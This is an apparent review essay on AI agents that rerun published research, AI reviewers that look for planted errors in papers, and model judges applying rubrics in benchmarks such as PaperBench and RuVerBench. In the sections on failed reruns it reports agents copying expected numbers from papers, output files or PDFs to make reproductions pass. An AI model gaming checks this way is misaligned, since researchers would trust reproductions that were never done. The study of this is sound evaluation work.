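Rerunning published work has exposed faults. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes Artisan, an agent that writes scripts to regenerate tables from software-engineering papers. The scripts reproduced 44 of 60 tables and helped reveal 20 mismatches between the papers and their released code or data. These mismatches affected 13 of the 23 papers. All 13 had earned a badge from conference reviewers who had checked that the materials were reusable.

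In nine of these cases, the released materials differed from those used for the paper. Another five were copying mistakes (one table had 1.15 instead of 0.15), four were rounding errors, and two were errors in the code or data. Baek and Pradel reported the 16 cases that weren't rounding errors, and the papers' authors confirmed 14 of them. This is some of the firmest evidence that reruns find real faults, though a person still had to decide in each case whether the paper or the materials were wrong.

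In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026), an agent redid calculations from 111 published physics papers. It wasn't asked to criticize the papers, but it raised substantive concerns about 47 of them (42%). The 42% is not a rate of confirmed errors, but in one paper on tungsten disulfide the agent was probably right. The paper reported a gap of 571 millielectronvolts between two energy levels, while the agent calculated 429, which is closer to the laboratory measurements of 400 to 410. The agent's result for a related material also matched the paper's to within 2%.

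Huang reports that 85 of the 88 individual concerns, or 96.6%, arose only after the agent had run a calculation. That share depends heavily on how the concerns are classified, and it fell to 71.6% when model judges reclassified them without seeing the original labels. In many cases the agent had already noted the substance of the problem while reading, and the calculation only quantified it.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 96 AI-generated research projects, each with a report and code. They checked by hand whether the code matched the report and whether rerunning it gave the reported numbers. These checks make it possible to compare running code with reading it.

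| | Code matches the report | Code does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun gives the reported numbers | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Rerun does not | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 96 |

Eight projects in the top row would have passed a check that only reran the code, even though their code didn't do what the report described. In one, the report credited an improvement to one statistical technique while the code used another. A rerun would miss this error because the code's output is the same whichever technique the report names. The code didn't match the report in 24% of the projects that reproduced and 32% of those that didn't, so a successful rerun was only weak evidence that the description was accurate.

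Shen and colleagues' own system, ReAgent, reads the code as well as running it, and the reading step caught seven of the eight. ReAgent also raised false alarms. Their figures imply that it flagged 39 projects for mismatched code, of which 23 had a mismatch. Another system that only read the code caught all 28 mismatched projects, but it did so by flagging 94 of the 96 projects.

The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another experiment with a similar split. Automated verifiers that received run logs detected nearly all the execution failures that researchers had planted, but fewer of the inconsistencies between paper and code.

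### Failed reruns and copied answers

A rerun may fail because of the agent's limitations, even if the paper is correct. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers when the code, data and trained model were all available, 27% when it had to train the model first, and 12% when there was no code. Missing materials can also make a capable agent's rerun fail. One of Shen and colleagues' projects had a reported image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66 because a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. ReAgent correctly recorded the rerun as blocked instead of treating the reported score as wrong.

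How strongly a failed rerun counts against a result therefore depends on how often the agent reproduces sound work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from published studies. Ten were impossible because data or code was missing. On the other 211, Claude Code succeeded about 93% of the time and OpenAI's Codex about 60%. If 10% of results in a field were wrong and wrong results never reproduced, a failed rerun by Claude Code would mean about a 62% chance that the result is wrong, compared with about 22% for Codex.

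A successful rerun can also be misleading if the agent knows the answer. In the same experiment, both agents recognized all ten impossible tasks when they had only the code and data. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's rate fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because they sometimes took the expected number from the paper. With a prompt that encouraged them to match the published findings, Codex's rate fell further to 60%, while Claude Code's was 70%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the results support MechEvalAgent's practice of withholding the report.

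Hiding the numbers doesn't fully prevent copying. Artisan receives each table with its digits replaced by question marks, and a separate judge checks how each script gets its results. Without that judge, the number of scripts that merely copied existing results rose from 2 to 21 out of 60. Some agents copied output files that came with the code, others extracted the table from the paper's PDF, and one downloaded the paper.

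Close agreement with a paper is also ambiguous when the agent does its own analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyzed data from published studies. Among the studies that people had also reanalyzed, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% and the people in 83%. The model's estimates of effect sizes also correlated more closely with the published ones (0.46) than with the human reanalysts' (0.11). The model may have been better at reconstructing the original method, or it may have leaned toward the answer it had read. Holtdirk and colleagues caution that closer agreement with the original does not mean greater accuracy, since the people were free to choose other defensible methods.

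### What a successful rerun cannot show

A flawed experiment can reproduce perfectly. Suppose that 5% of patients have a disease and a screening program declares every patient healthy. Anyone who reruns the code will get the reported accuracy of 95%, but accuracy is the wrong metric because the program can score 95% without finding a single case.

Rerunning the code also doesn't reveal whether test answers leaked into training. Shen and colleagues found seven cases of leakage in their 96 projects. A model that has seen the answers will score just as well on the second run as on the first, so somebody has to inspect the code or data to find the problem. Shen and colleagues also point out that a project can rest on bad assumptions or an unsuitable design even if its code matches its report in every detail. A rerun won't reveal experiments that the researchers ran but left out of the paper,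 either.

New data can expose some of these problems, but the evaluator still has to interpret the outcome. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 social-science claims that people had already tried to replicate with new data, 20 of them successfully. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 95 out of 100 for carrying out the analysis, but they matched the human replicators' verdicts on only 77% and 67% of the claims, respectively. Some errors came from translating the original code into Python, because the new program could run without crashing but give different numbers.

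Huang's project includes a mistake in interpretation that rerunning the code would have reproduced. After the survey of 111 papers, the agent examined one of them in depth and calculated three vibration frequencies for a thin layer of arsenic. It drew a straight line through them and reported the negative value where the line met the axis. The relationship should have been curved, so the negative value came from the fit, not the material. A workshop reviewer found the mistake by reading the manuscript.

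## How many errors in research do model reviewers find?

Most model reviewers look for errors by reading the manuscript, which is how somebody found the mistake in the arsenic calculation. In a large test from November 2026, the best systems found roughly 60 to 80% of the errors that researchers planted in real papers. One leading model with a one-sentence prompt found only 11 to 12%. Nobody knows how many of the authors' own errors these systems would find.

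### Planting errors

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains, so researchers plant errors and measure the share that a reviewer finds, called its recall or detection rate. In Song's experiment, a fresh session found about 27% of the planted errors.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones because they usually change one place in a paper and leave the rest unchanged. In one altered astrophysics paper, the abstract gave a sample of 140 dwarf galaxies while a table still listed 14. A careful reader can catch that without knowing any astronomy. An author who had miscounted the galaxies would probably have used the wrong number throughout, so the numbers would match. Some natural errors do create contradictions, such as the copying mistakes that Baek and Pradel found in published tables, but a bad assumption or a missing control group doesn't leave two numbers that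 disagree.

The method can also underestimate how many errors a reviewer detects. If the planted error is a spelling mistake, a reviewer may detect it but leave it out as too minor, which counts as a miss.

### 357 errors in 30 preprints

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 15 preprints from astrophysics and 15 from machine learning. All 30 appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the originals. Earlier tests of this kind had mostly used machine-learning papers, and only one had properly checked for false alarms on unaltered papers.

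The errors were of four types and three levels of severity. These examples come from the astrophysics papers:

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A result quoted from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | A cited finding loses the condition that limited it | An upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A ratio in the abstract changes from 0.34 to 0.35 | A 200-fold speedup turns 13 hours into 6 minutes instead of 4 | Two parts of a whole add up to 115% |
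| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | A product replaces a sum | A standard formula is wrong |
| General issues | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The text refers to checks that appear nowhere in the paper | The abstract contradicts the results |

A language model proposed each change, and a program accepted it only if the altered file still compiled and the reference itself stayed the same. Every paper had one unaltered copy and three altered copies, and each altered copy had one error of each type. That gives 12 errors per paper and 180 in total for machine learning. Astrophysics had 177 because one paper contained too few equations for mathematical errors.

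Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve reviewer systems. Six of them paired a single model (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) with either a short or a long prompt. The short prompt was just a request for a referee report, while the long one contained almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Two more used Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, with the same two prompts, and three were reviewers already available to the public. The last was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines models from three developers with separate checks for each type of error.

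| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
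| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

In both fields, the share of errors found with the short prompt differs by about 50 percentage points between the best and worst of the three models. The gap is widest for errors in mathematics and numbers. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 73.8% of the mathematical errors and Gemini found 2.4%. A figure for the share of errors that language models find therefore means little unless the model is specified.

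Detection rates also depend on the prompt, so any report of them should specify which prompt was used. The 6,000-word prompt more than tripled Gemini's detection rate in astrophysics and more than quadrupled it in machine learning. Gemini could evidently find many errors that it didn't report when asked only for a referee report. Most of the gain doesn't require such a long prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error and gave a brief example of each. With it, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, almost the same as Skepthical.

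But a reviewer given a prompt that lists the four types also knows roughly what the test contains. A referee with a real manuscript has no such list. The higher detection rates therefore apply to reviewers who know what kinds of mistakes to look for. The rates with the short prompt may better reflect what a researcher gets by pasting in a paper and asking for a review.

The last two systems in the table are small models trained to review papers, one on about 79,000 conference reviews. They missed almost all the errors, including more than 95% of the blatant ones. Learning to write text that resembles a review apparently doesn't teach a small model to find errors. The Stanford system did much better but was at a disadvantage because it reads only the first 15 pages of a paper.

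Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones, except among general issues. In machine learning, the nine systems that found a meaningful number of errors detected on average 71% of the subtle general issues, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle issues were typos and similar mistakes, while the clear ones included references to nonexistent evidence and contradictions between methods and results, which matter more to whether a study is sound.

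### What tools and cited papers added

Claude Code could run programs, read files and download papers. With the short prompt, it only read the PDF and replied, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 programs to check the astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of the numerical errors, more than any other system. It scored 12 points higher on numerical errors and 16 points higher on mathematical errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did with the same prompt but no tools. In machine learning, where the papers contained fewer equations, the tools made no significant difference.

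Even with the long prompt, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical checks citations as a fixed step. One model selects up to ten important statements that rely on references, software downloads the cited papers from arXiv, and another model compares each statement with the paper it cites. A second pass checks up to three more statements that look suspicious.

The effect depends on the field, as a comparison with GPT-5.5 on the long prompt illustrates:

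| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18.2% | 46.7% | 57.8% | 53.3% |
| Numbers | 79.5% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 73.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| General issues | 72.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system in the main comparison found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, three systems that did not read any cited papers found slightly more of them than Skepthical, though the differences were not significant.

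Zubeldia and colleagues give two explanations for why the models detected a larger share of errors in machine learning than in astrophysics. First, the machine-learning set had more errors that anyone who knew the field could have caught, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. These made up 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning and 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Second, the models seem to know the machine-learning literature better. Across the three single models with the long prompt, the detection rate was 16.7% in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. The machine-learning rate would still have been 39.6% if both fields had contained the same mix of errors, so the mix accounts for only about a quarter of the difference.

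This is plausible, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in the astrophysics papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in the machine-learning papers. Gemini's citation errors may have been easier to spot.

Skepthical's results suggest that downloading papers helped it find citation errors in astrophysics. It found 21, and its citation check identified 11 of them. The ten found by other parts of the review would alone have given it a detection rate of 22%, about the same as the better systems without retrieval. Most of the errors that the citation check missed were in statements it had never selected for checking. The mathematics check identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found, and models reading the whole paper found the rest.

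### False alarms

A reviewer can find every error by objecting to every sentence, so the results on the 30 unaltered copies matter as much as those on the altered ones. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, less than 10% of the objections to the unaltered copies were clearly wrong. For Skepthical, the share was 2.8% of 106 objections to the astrophysics papers and 4.0% of 99 objections to the machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt nearly matched Skepthical's detection rate, but 17.1% of its objections to the astrophysics papers were clearly wrong.

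Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Of those raised by the stronger systems, 30% were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their objections about general issues.

These rates are shares of objections, so a reviewer can lower its rate by adding safe remarks. On the machine-learning papers, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 objections were wrong with the short prompt (9%), compared with 9 of 69 with the long prompt (13%), so its rate rose even though it made fewer wrong objections. An "unaltered" paper may also contain real errors, so each objection has to be judged right or wrong. For mathematics, Skepthical's own mathematics module did the judging. If the module misreads an equation when it reviews a paper, it may misread the equation again when it judges the review, and the false alarm would not be counted. Skepthical's low rate is therefore less convincing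 for mathematics than for the other types.

### Who marked the reviews

Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority vote whether each review had mentioned each planted error. If they were unsure or split, one of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the case again with the full paper. All three agreed in 93.5% of cases, but agreement was easier to reach because they had a description of each error and only needed to look for it in the review.

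To check the panel, one of the researchers judged the reviews of one astrophysics paper without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written which review. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, a kappa of 0.91. In all five disagreements, the panel credited a reviewer with finding an error and the researcher did not, so the panel counted 46 detections and the researcher counted 41. If the panel overcounted by the same proportion on every paper, a reported detection rate of 70% would really be about 62%. One paper and one annotator are too little evidence to justify correcting the results, but they suggest that any bias favors the reviewers.

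The false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. They depend on the panel that judged objections about general issues in the unaltered papers, which had a harder task and no answer key. Its members' verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for the other panel, and nobody checked them against a person's.

Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, importance, missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because these have no clear right answer. They also tested no human reviewers, and without a human result on the same papers, we cannot tell whether finding 70% of the errors is good or bad for a referee.

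### Claude's reviews and paid experts' reviews

The strongest result in favor of model reviewers comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compares them directly with human reviewers. The papers and human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. The experts had to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The data include 134 human reviews of 124 papers, ten of which were reviewed twice.

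Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the experts and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared Claude's review with the expert's, with each pair presented in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

With web search, Claude won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the experts won none, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5 picked a different winner when the order of the reviews changed. Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives average ratings of 8.7 out of 10 for Claude and 6.0 for the experts. Claude's lead was largest for comments on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), which many of the experts did not mention, and on sources (9.55 against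 4.73). Web search explains much of the lead on sources, since Claude won only 62% of the comparisons in that area without it.

To test whether the judge favored reviews written in another language model's style, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 expert reviews in its own style while keeping their points. Sina reports that none of the rewritten reviews won and that their average rating fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. Claude's reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. When Claude and GPT swapped roles as reviewer and judge, the AI reviews still won more than 90% of the time. These checks make it unlikely that wording or length explains the result. They don't rule out that GPT-5.5 and Claude have similar criteria for which points are worth making, because the rewriting didn't change the experts' points.

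GPT-5.5 also saw only the reviews in the main comparison, so it could have rewarded criticism that sounded good but was false. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a later check, when GPT-5.5 was given the manuscript too, it still preferred Claude's review in at least 132 pairs.

There is less evidence from human judges. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews each without knowing who had written them, and they chose Claude's in 26 of 30 cases. They apparently all saw the same ten pairs, since Sina reports how often they agreed with one another (80%), so their choices cover only ten papers. GPT-5.5 almost always chose Claude's review, so its 87% agreement with the editors reflects the same 26 of 30 choices. Sina finds it remarkable that this is higher than the editors' agreement with one another, but a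 judge that always picked Claude without reading anything would have agreed with them equally often, and its kappa would be 0. The editors' choices are good evidence that Claude's reviews were better liked, but they don't show that GPT-5.5 can tell a good review from a bad one.

The check for false statements may be the most informative part of the study. A model compared each claim in the reviews with the manuscript and marked it wrong if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer said there were no robustness checks when the paper reported some. It marked 152 of the experts' 956 claims wrong (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) for Claude without web search. A person rechecked 90 of these verdicts and agreed with 87, and the three mistakes had all counted against Claude. The model also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had planted in reviews to test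 it.

The experts misdescribed papers almost three times as often as Claude did. This comparison measures precision but does not show what either of them overlooked, since a review can contain only true statements and still miss the mistake that invalidates the paper. King and Worthington did not plant errors in the manuscripts, so their study cannot provide the human detection rate missing from Zubeldia and colleagues' study.

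King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. The Unjournal, a platform that pays experts to evaluate working papers and publishes the results, has tried to track this for its human evaluations. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 57 evaluations, 16 papers received a formal written response from their authors and at least five showed clear evidence of substantial revision. A comparable count for Claude's reviews would be better evidence of their usefulness than another round of ratings.

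Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, points out that almost all the papers were quantitative, that a language model generated the areas on which the reviews were compared, and that the editors may not have known the papers' subjects well. Erz still accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them for that. The choice of areas probably favors a thorough reviewer over a selective one, since an expert who spends two pages on a paper's one fatal flaw says little about its figures. But rapidPeer had asked its experts to be comprehensive, so the comparison at least judged them on the work they had agreed to do.

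### Other comparisons with human reviewers

King and Worthington mention two other studies from 2026, which differ on whether humans or models review better. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did about 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal. In the other, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which came from AI. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

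These results don't really contradict each other. The first study looked at the content of the reviews and the second asked editors for ratings, and a review can be clear, polite and well organized without covering much. Klotzbücher and colleagues, who also cite the *BMJ Open* study, add that its AI reviews focused less on interpretation and originality, which a planted-error test doesn't measure. The choice of model may also have contributed to the difference, since models differed widely in Zubeldia and colleagues' test.

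Another way to compare reviews is to judge each comment separately. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) had expert scientists do this, and then compared public AI reviewers on 78 papers. CMU's own reviewer made 4.7 comments per paper with a precision of 95.5%. The Stanford reviewer made 11.1 comments per paper with a precision of 59.8%, and OpenAIReview made 18.6 with a precision of 57.6%. Multiplying comments per paper by precision gives about 4.5 good comments per paper for CMU's reviewer, 6.6 for Stanford's and 10.7 for OpenAIReview. An author with time to sort through the comments might prefer OpenAIReview, while an editor who has to act on them might prefer CMU's reviewer.

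The CMU researchers also compared whole reviews, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, a much closer result than King and Worthington's. Both results could be right, because GPT-5.2 is an older model than Claude Opus 4.8 and the top-rated of several reviewers is harder to beat than a single reviewer.

### Ratings and acceptance

Editors and funders often want to know how good a paper is, as well as what is wrong with it. Klotzbücher and colleagues had GPT-5 Pro evaluate 60 working papers in economics and social science from The Unjournal, using the same rubric as the platform's human evaluators. With one prompt and no tools, the model gave each paper a percentile rating on seven criteria. Its ranking for overall quality agreed with a human evaluator's at least as well as two human evaluators' agreed with each other.

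GPT-5 Pro's ratings, however, were bunched toward the middle of the scale. If a model places every paper between the 55th and 70th percentiles, a funder who supports only papers above the 80th would reject them all, even if the model ranked them correctly. GPT-5 Pro also varied in how many of the experts' concerns it identified, so a model can agree with experts about how good a paper is without finding the problems they found.

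Agreement with conference ratings has been much worse. For papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, researchers found no review method with a kappa above 0.112, which is barely better than chance. Ratings are hard to predict partly because human reviewers often disagree, which King and Worthington list among the well-known problems of peer review. Ratings also depend on novelty and importance, so a reviewer could find every planted error and still predict acceptance poorly. For example, a paper with a wrong sign in one equation may deserve acceptance once somebody corrects it, while a paper without errors may contribute too little to publish.

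Judging the work of AI research agents also appears to be difficult. In *REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark for judges of these agents, the judges scored below 55%. This score isn't directly comparable to a detection rate or a share of comparisons won, because the task is different.

*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) proposes dividing the work accordingly. Models would help authors improve their papers, while an accountable editor, with trusted human reviewers, would decide what a journal should publish. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence was more cautious. It kept its human reviewers and added one clearly labeled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review, which King and Worthington describe as the largest deployment so far.

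## How far do the results depend on rubrics written by people?

Most of the reviewers in the previous section wrote down whatever they noticed. Evaluations of AI research agents more often give a judge a rubric, so the score depends heavily on the people who wrote the rubric. Judges now apply clearly worded items about as accurately as people do, but a rubric can leave out something important or give too much weight to minor successes.

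Comparing a judge's verdicts with an expert's can't reveal either of these problems, because the judge and the expert grade the same items. The comparison of MechEvalAgent with human experts had the same limitation.

### How PaperBench turns verdicts into a score

OpenAI's developers took unusual care over the rubrics for *PaperBench*. In this benchmark, agents receive one of 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and must write code from scratch that reproduces its results. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items that the judge grades, or about 416 per paper.

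Each rubric is a tree. At the top is a broad outcome, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The writers split it into narrower outcomes until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge gives a pass (1) or a fail (0) to the items at the ends of the branches, called leaves. Every other score is a weighted average of the scores directly below it:

Score = sum of (weight × score below) / sum of weights

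The three types of leaf concern whether the code seems to implement a method correctly, whether a step ran, and whether the output supports a particular finding in the paper. Findings alone could define a successful replication, but the developers also wanted to give partial credit to agents that completed only part of it.

A small rubric tree for an invented paper can serve as an example. The paper reports that a new training method raises accuracy, and a second experiment tests the method on mislabeled data. Two agents try to replicate the paper.

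| Branch (weight) | Item (weight) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (3) | Code implements the method (1) | Pass | Pass |
| Main experiment (3) | Training runs to the end (1) | Pass | Pass |
| Main experiment (3) | Accuracy rises as reported (2) | Fail | Pass |
| Mislabeled data (1) | Code adds the wrong labels (1) | Pass | Fail |
| Mislabeled data (1) | Accuracy falls as reported (1) | Pass | Fail |

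Agent A gets (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 for the main experiment and 1 for the second. Agent B gets 1 and 0. Their total scores are:

Agent A: (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 62.5%

Agent B: (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 75%

Now suppose the rubric's writers decide that the second experiment deserves a weight of 2 instead of 1:

Agent A: (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 70%

Agent B: (3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 60%

The ranking has reversed although every verdict is the same, so even a judge that agreed with the experts on all ten verdicts could produce either ranking, depending on the weight given to the second experiment. The order flips at a weight of 1.5, and people who know the paper well could easily disagree about whether the weight should be 1 or 2.

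A rubric's level of detail also affects how much each requirement counts. If somebody starts from the original weights and replaces "training runs to the end" with three items, one for each of three datasets, each with a weight of 1, Agent A passes all three. Its score for the main experiment rises from 2/4 to 4/6 and its total rises to 75%, level with Agent B. Agent A's work hasn't improved, but a requirement it met now makes up more of the rubric.

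In *PaperBench*, people weight each rubric item by how important its outcome is, not how hard it is to achieve. The final score is an average that counts every paper equally, but the rubrics range from 94 to 2,551 nodes (leaves and branches together). A typical item in the shortest rubric therefore affects the final score over 20 times as much as one in the longest.

The published results are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, the best agent in the main test, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. In RECLAIM, which has the closest recent figure, the strongest agent reproduced 12% of machine-learning papers without access to their code. That figure is a share of papers, while the earlier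 scores are shares of rubric items, so comparing them can't show how much agents have improved.

### How accurately judges apply the items

To choose a judge, the developers built a second benchmark called JudgeEval. Experts graded partial replications of five papers by hand, and the developers compared several models' grades with the experts' grades.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
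| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because o1 cost more than twelve times as much and was barely better. The accuracy of o3-mini was 0.83, so it got about one rubric item in six wrong. That figure comes from replications of only five papers, which is a small sample even with hundreds of items each. The items for one replication concern the same code, so a judge that misunderstands the code may get many of them wrong.

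The judge also receives different files for different rubric items. When it checks a finding, it receives the run's output and log but not the main source code. A program that simply wrote the expected number to a file could pass that item, so the rubric needs other items that check the code to catch this.

Newer models now provide better evidence. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a collection of 2,458 cases in which a judge must decide whether a piece of work satisfies one rubric item. The work is a research report in 1,615 cases and the full record of a coding agent's session in the other 843. The session records are on average about seven times as long as the reports.

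Two groups of people independently labeled every case. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which a judge can't raise by passing everything. The invented judge at the start of this report agreed with the experts on 85% of items, but its balanced accuracy would be 72% because it missed half of the faulty items.

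| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are about as accurate as the people. This is impressive, especially since the final labels came partly from those people's own verdicts, which gives the people an advantage. But no judge was best at both tasks, and a small model that did nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on reports fell far behind it on coding sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 72.1% on items about the use of tools. To grade such an item, a judge may have to check every command in the session, and a single exception fails the item.

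In one of the paper's examples, a rubric item requires that a coding assistant not reveal its hidden instructions. A user asks the assistant for a secret key, and it refuses, but it explains the refusal by citing the hidden rule against sharing secrets. The judge passed the assistant for keeping the key secret, when it should have failed the assistant for revealing the rule.

These results apply to clear items. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a requirement for "most up-to-date" information that gave no date. They also used only pass-or-fail verdicts, because partial credit leaves much more room for subjective judgement. A judge may do worse with an ordinary rubric that nobody has cleaned up.

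Even an accurate judge will usually make a mistake somewhere in a long rubric. A judge that is right 94.7% of the time will get about 1.4 items wrong, on average, on a report with 26 items. If its mistakes are independent, it will grade only about 24% of reports without any mistake. These mistakes make little difference to an average over many reports, but a single one can change whether somebody accepts the work if that decision depends on one item.

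### Whether the items cover what matters

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one of the collections from which RuVerBench took its cases, has an average of 26 items per request. It contains 101 research requests, on subjects from AI to consumer advice, and 2,593 items in total. No model drafted any of the items. For each request, one person wrote the question and the rubric, a second reviewed them and worked with the first on revisions, and a third made the final changes.

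Many of the rubric items cover things that the request doesn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should probably include its side effects. Other items carry negative weights and penalize likely mistakes. Both kinds depend on what the writers anticipated. Sharma and colleagues call the writers experts, meaning people with a strong scientific or technical background who are good at designing such tasks. The writers chose familiar subjects but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

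The best research agents satisfied less than 68% of these rubrics on average. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents missing implicit requirements and reasoning poorly about the information they found. The score therefore partly measures how far the agents share the rubric writers' expectations. If a specialist would have expected different things, the scores could be too low or too high, and comparing verdicts would not reveal the error.

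*PaperBench* illustrates how much the choice of rubric items can matter. It has a cheaper version that omits the items that require running the code. o1 scored 43.4% on that version, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark in a similar setup. The correlation between o1's results on the two versions was only 0.48, so grading only the code would have given a poor idea of how well o1 replicated the papers.

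A rubric can also penalize good work if it treats one existing solution as the standard. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), models write plans for experiments, and a judge scores each plan from 0 to 5 in several areas. A plan gets full marks for its choice of metrics only if every experiment uses the same metrics as the corresponding experiment in the original study, so a plan with a better metric would lose points. This is less of a problem in *PaperBench*, where the task is to reproduce an existing paper, though a rubric based on a flawed paper would reward an agent for reproducing the flaw.

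I can't find a reliable way to measure a rubric's coverage in any of these works, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure it from the rubric alone. A reviewer could search for problems without the rubric, then count how many of them no rubric item covers. Bai and colleagues remark that MechEvalAgent seemed to find more problems without its checklist, which suggests that the number could be substantial.

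### Rubrics written by models

Good rubrics take a lot of work. Sharma and colleagues report that theirs took more than 2,800 hours of human labor, over an hour per item. *PaperBench*'s developers found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. In many evaluations, a model therefore writes the rubrics.

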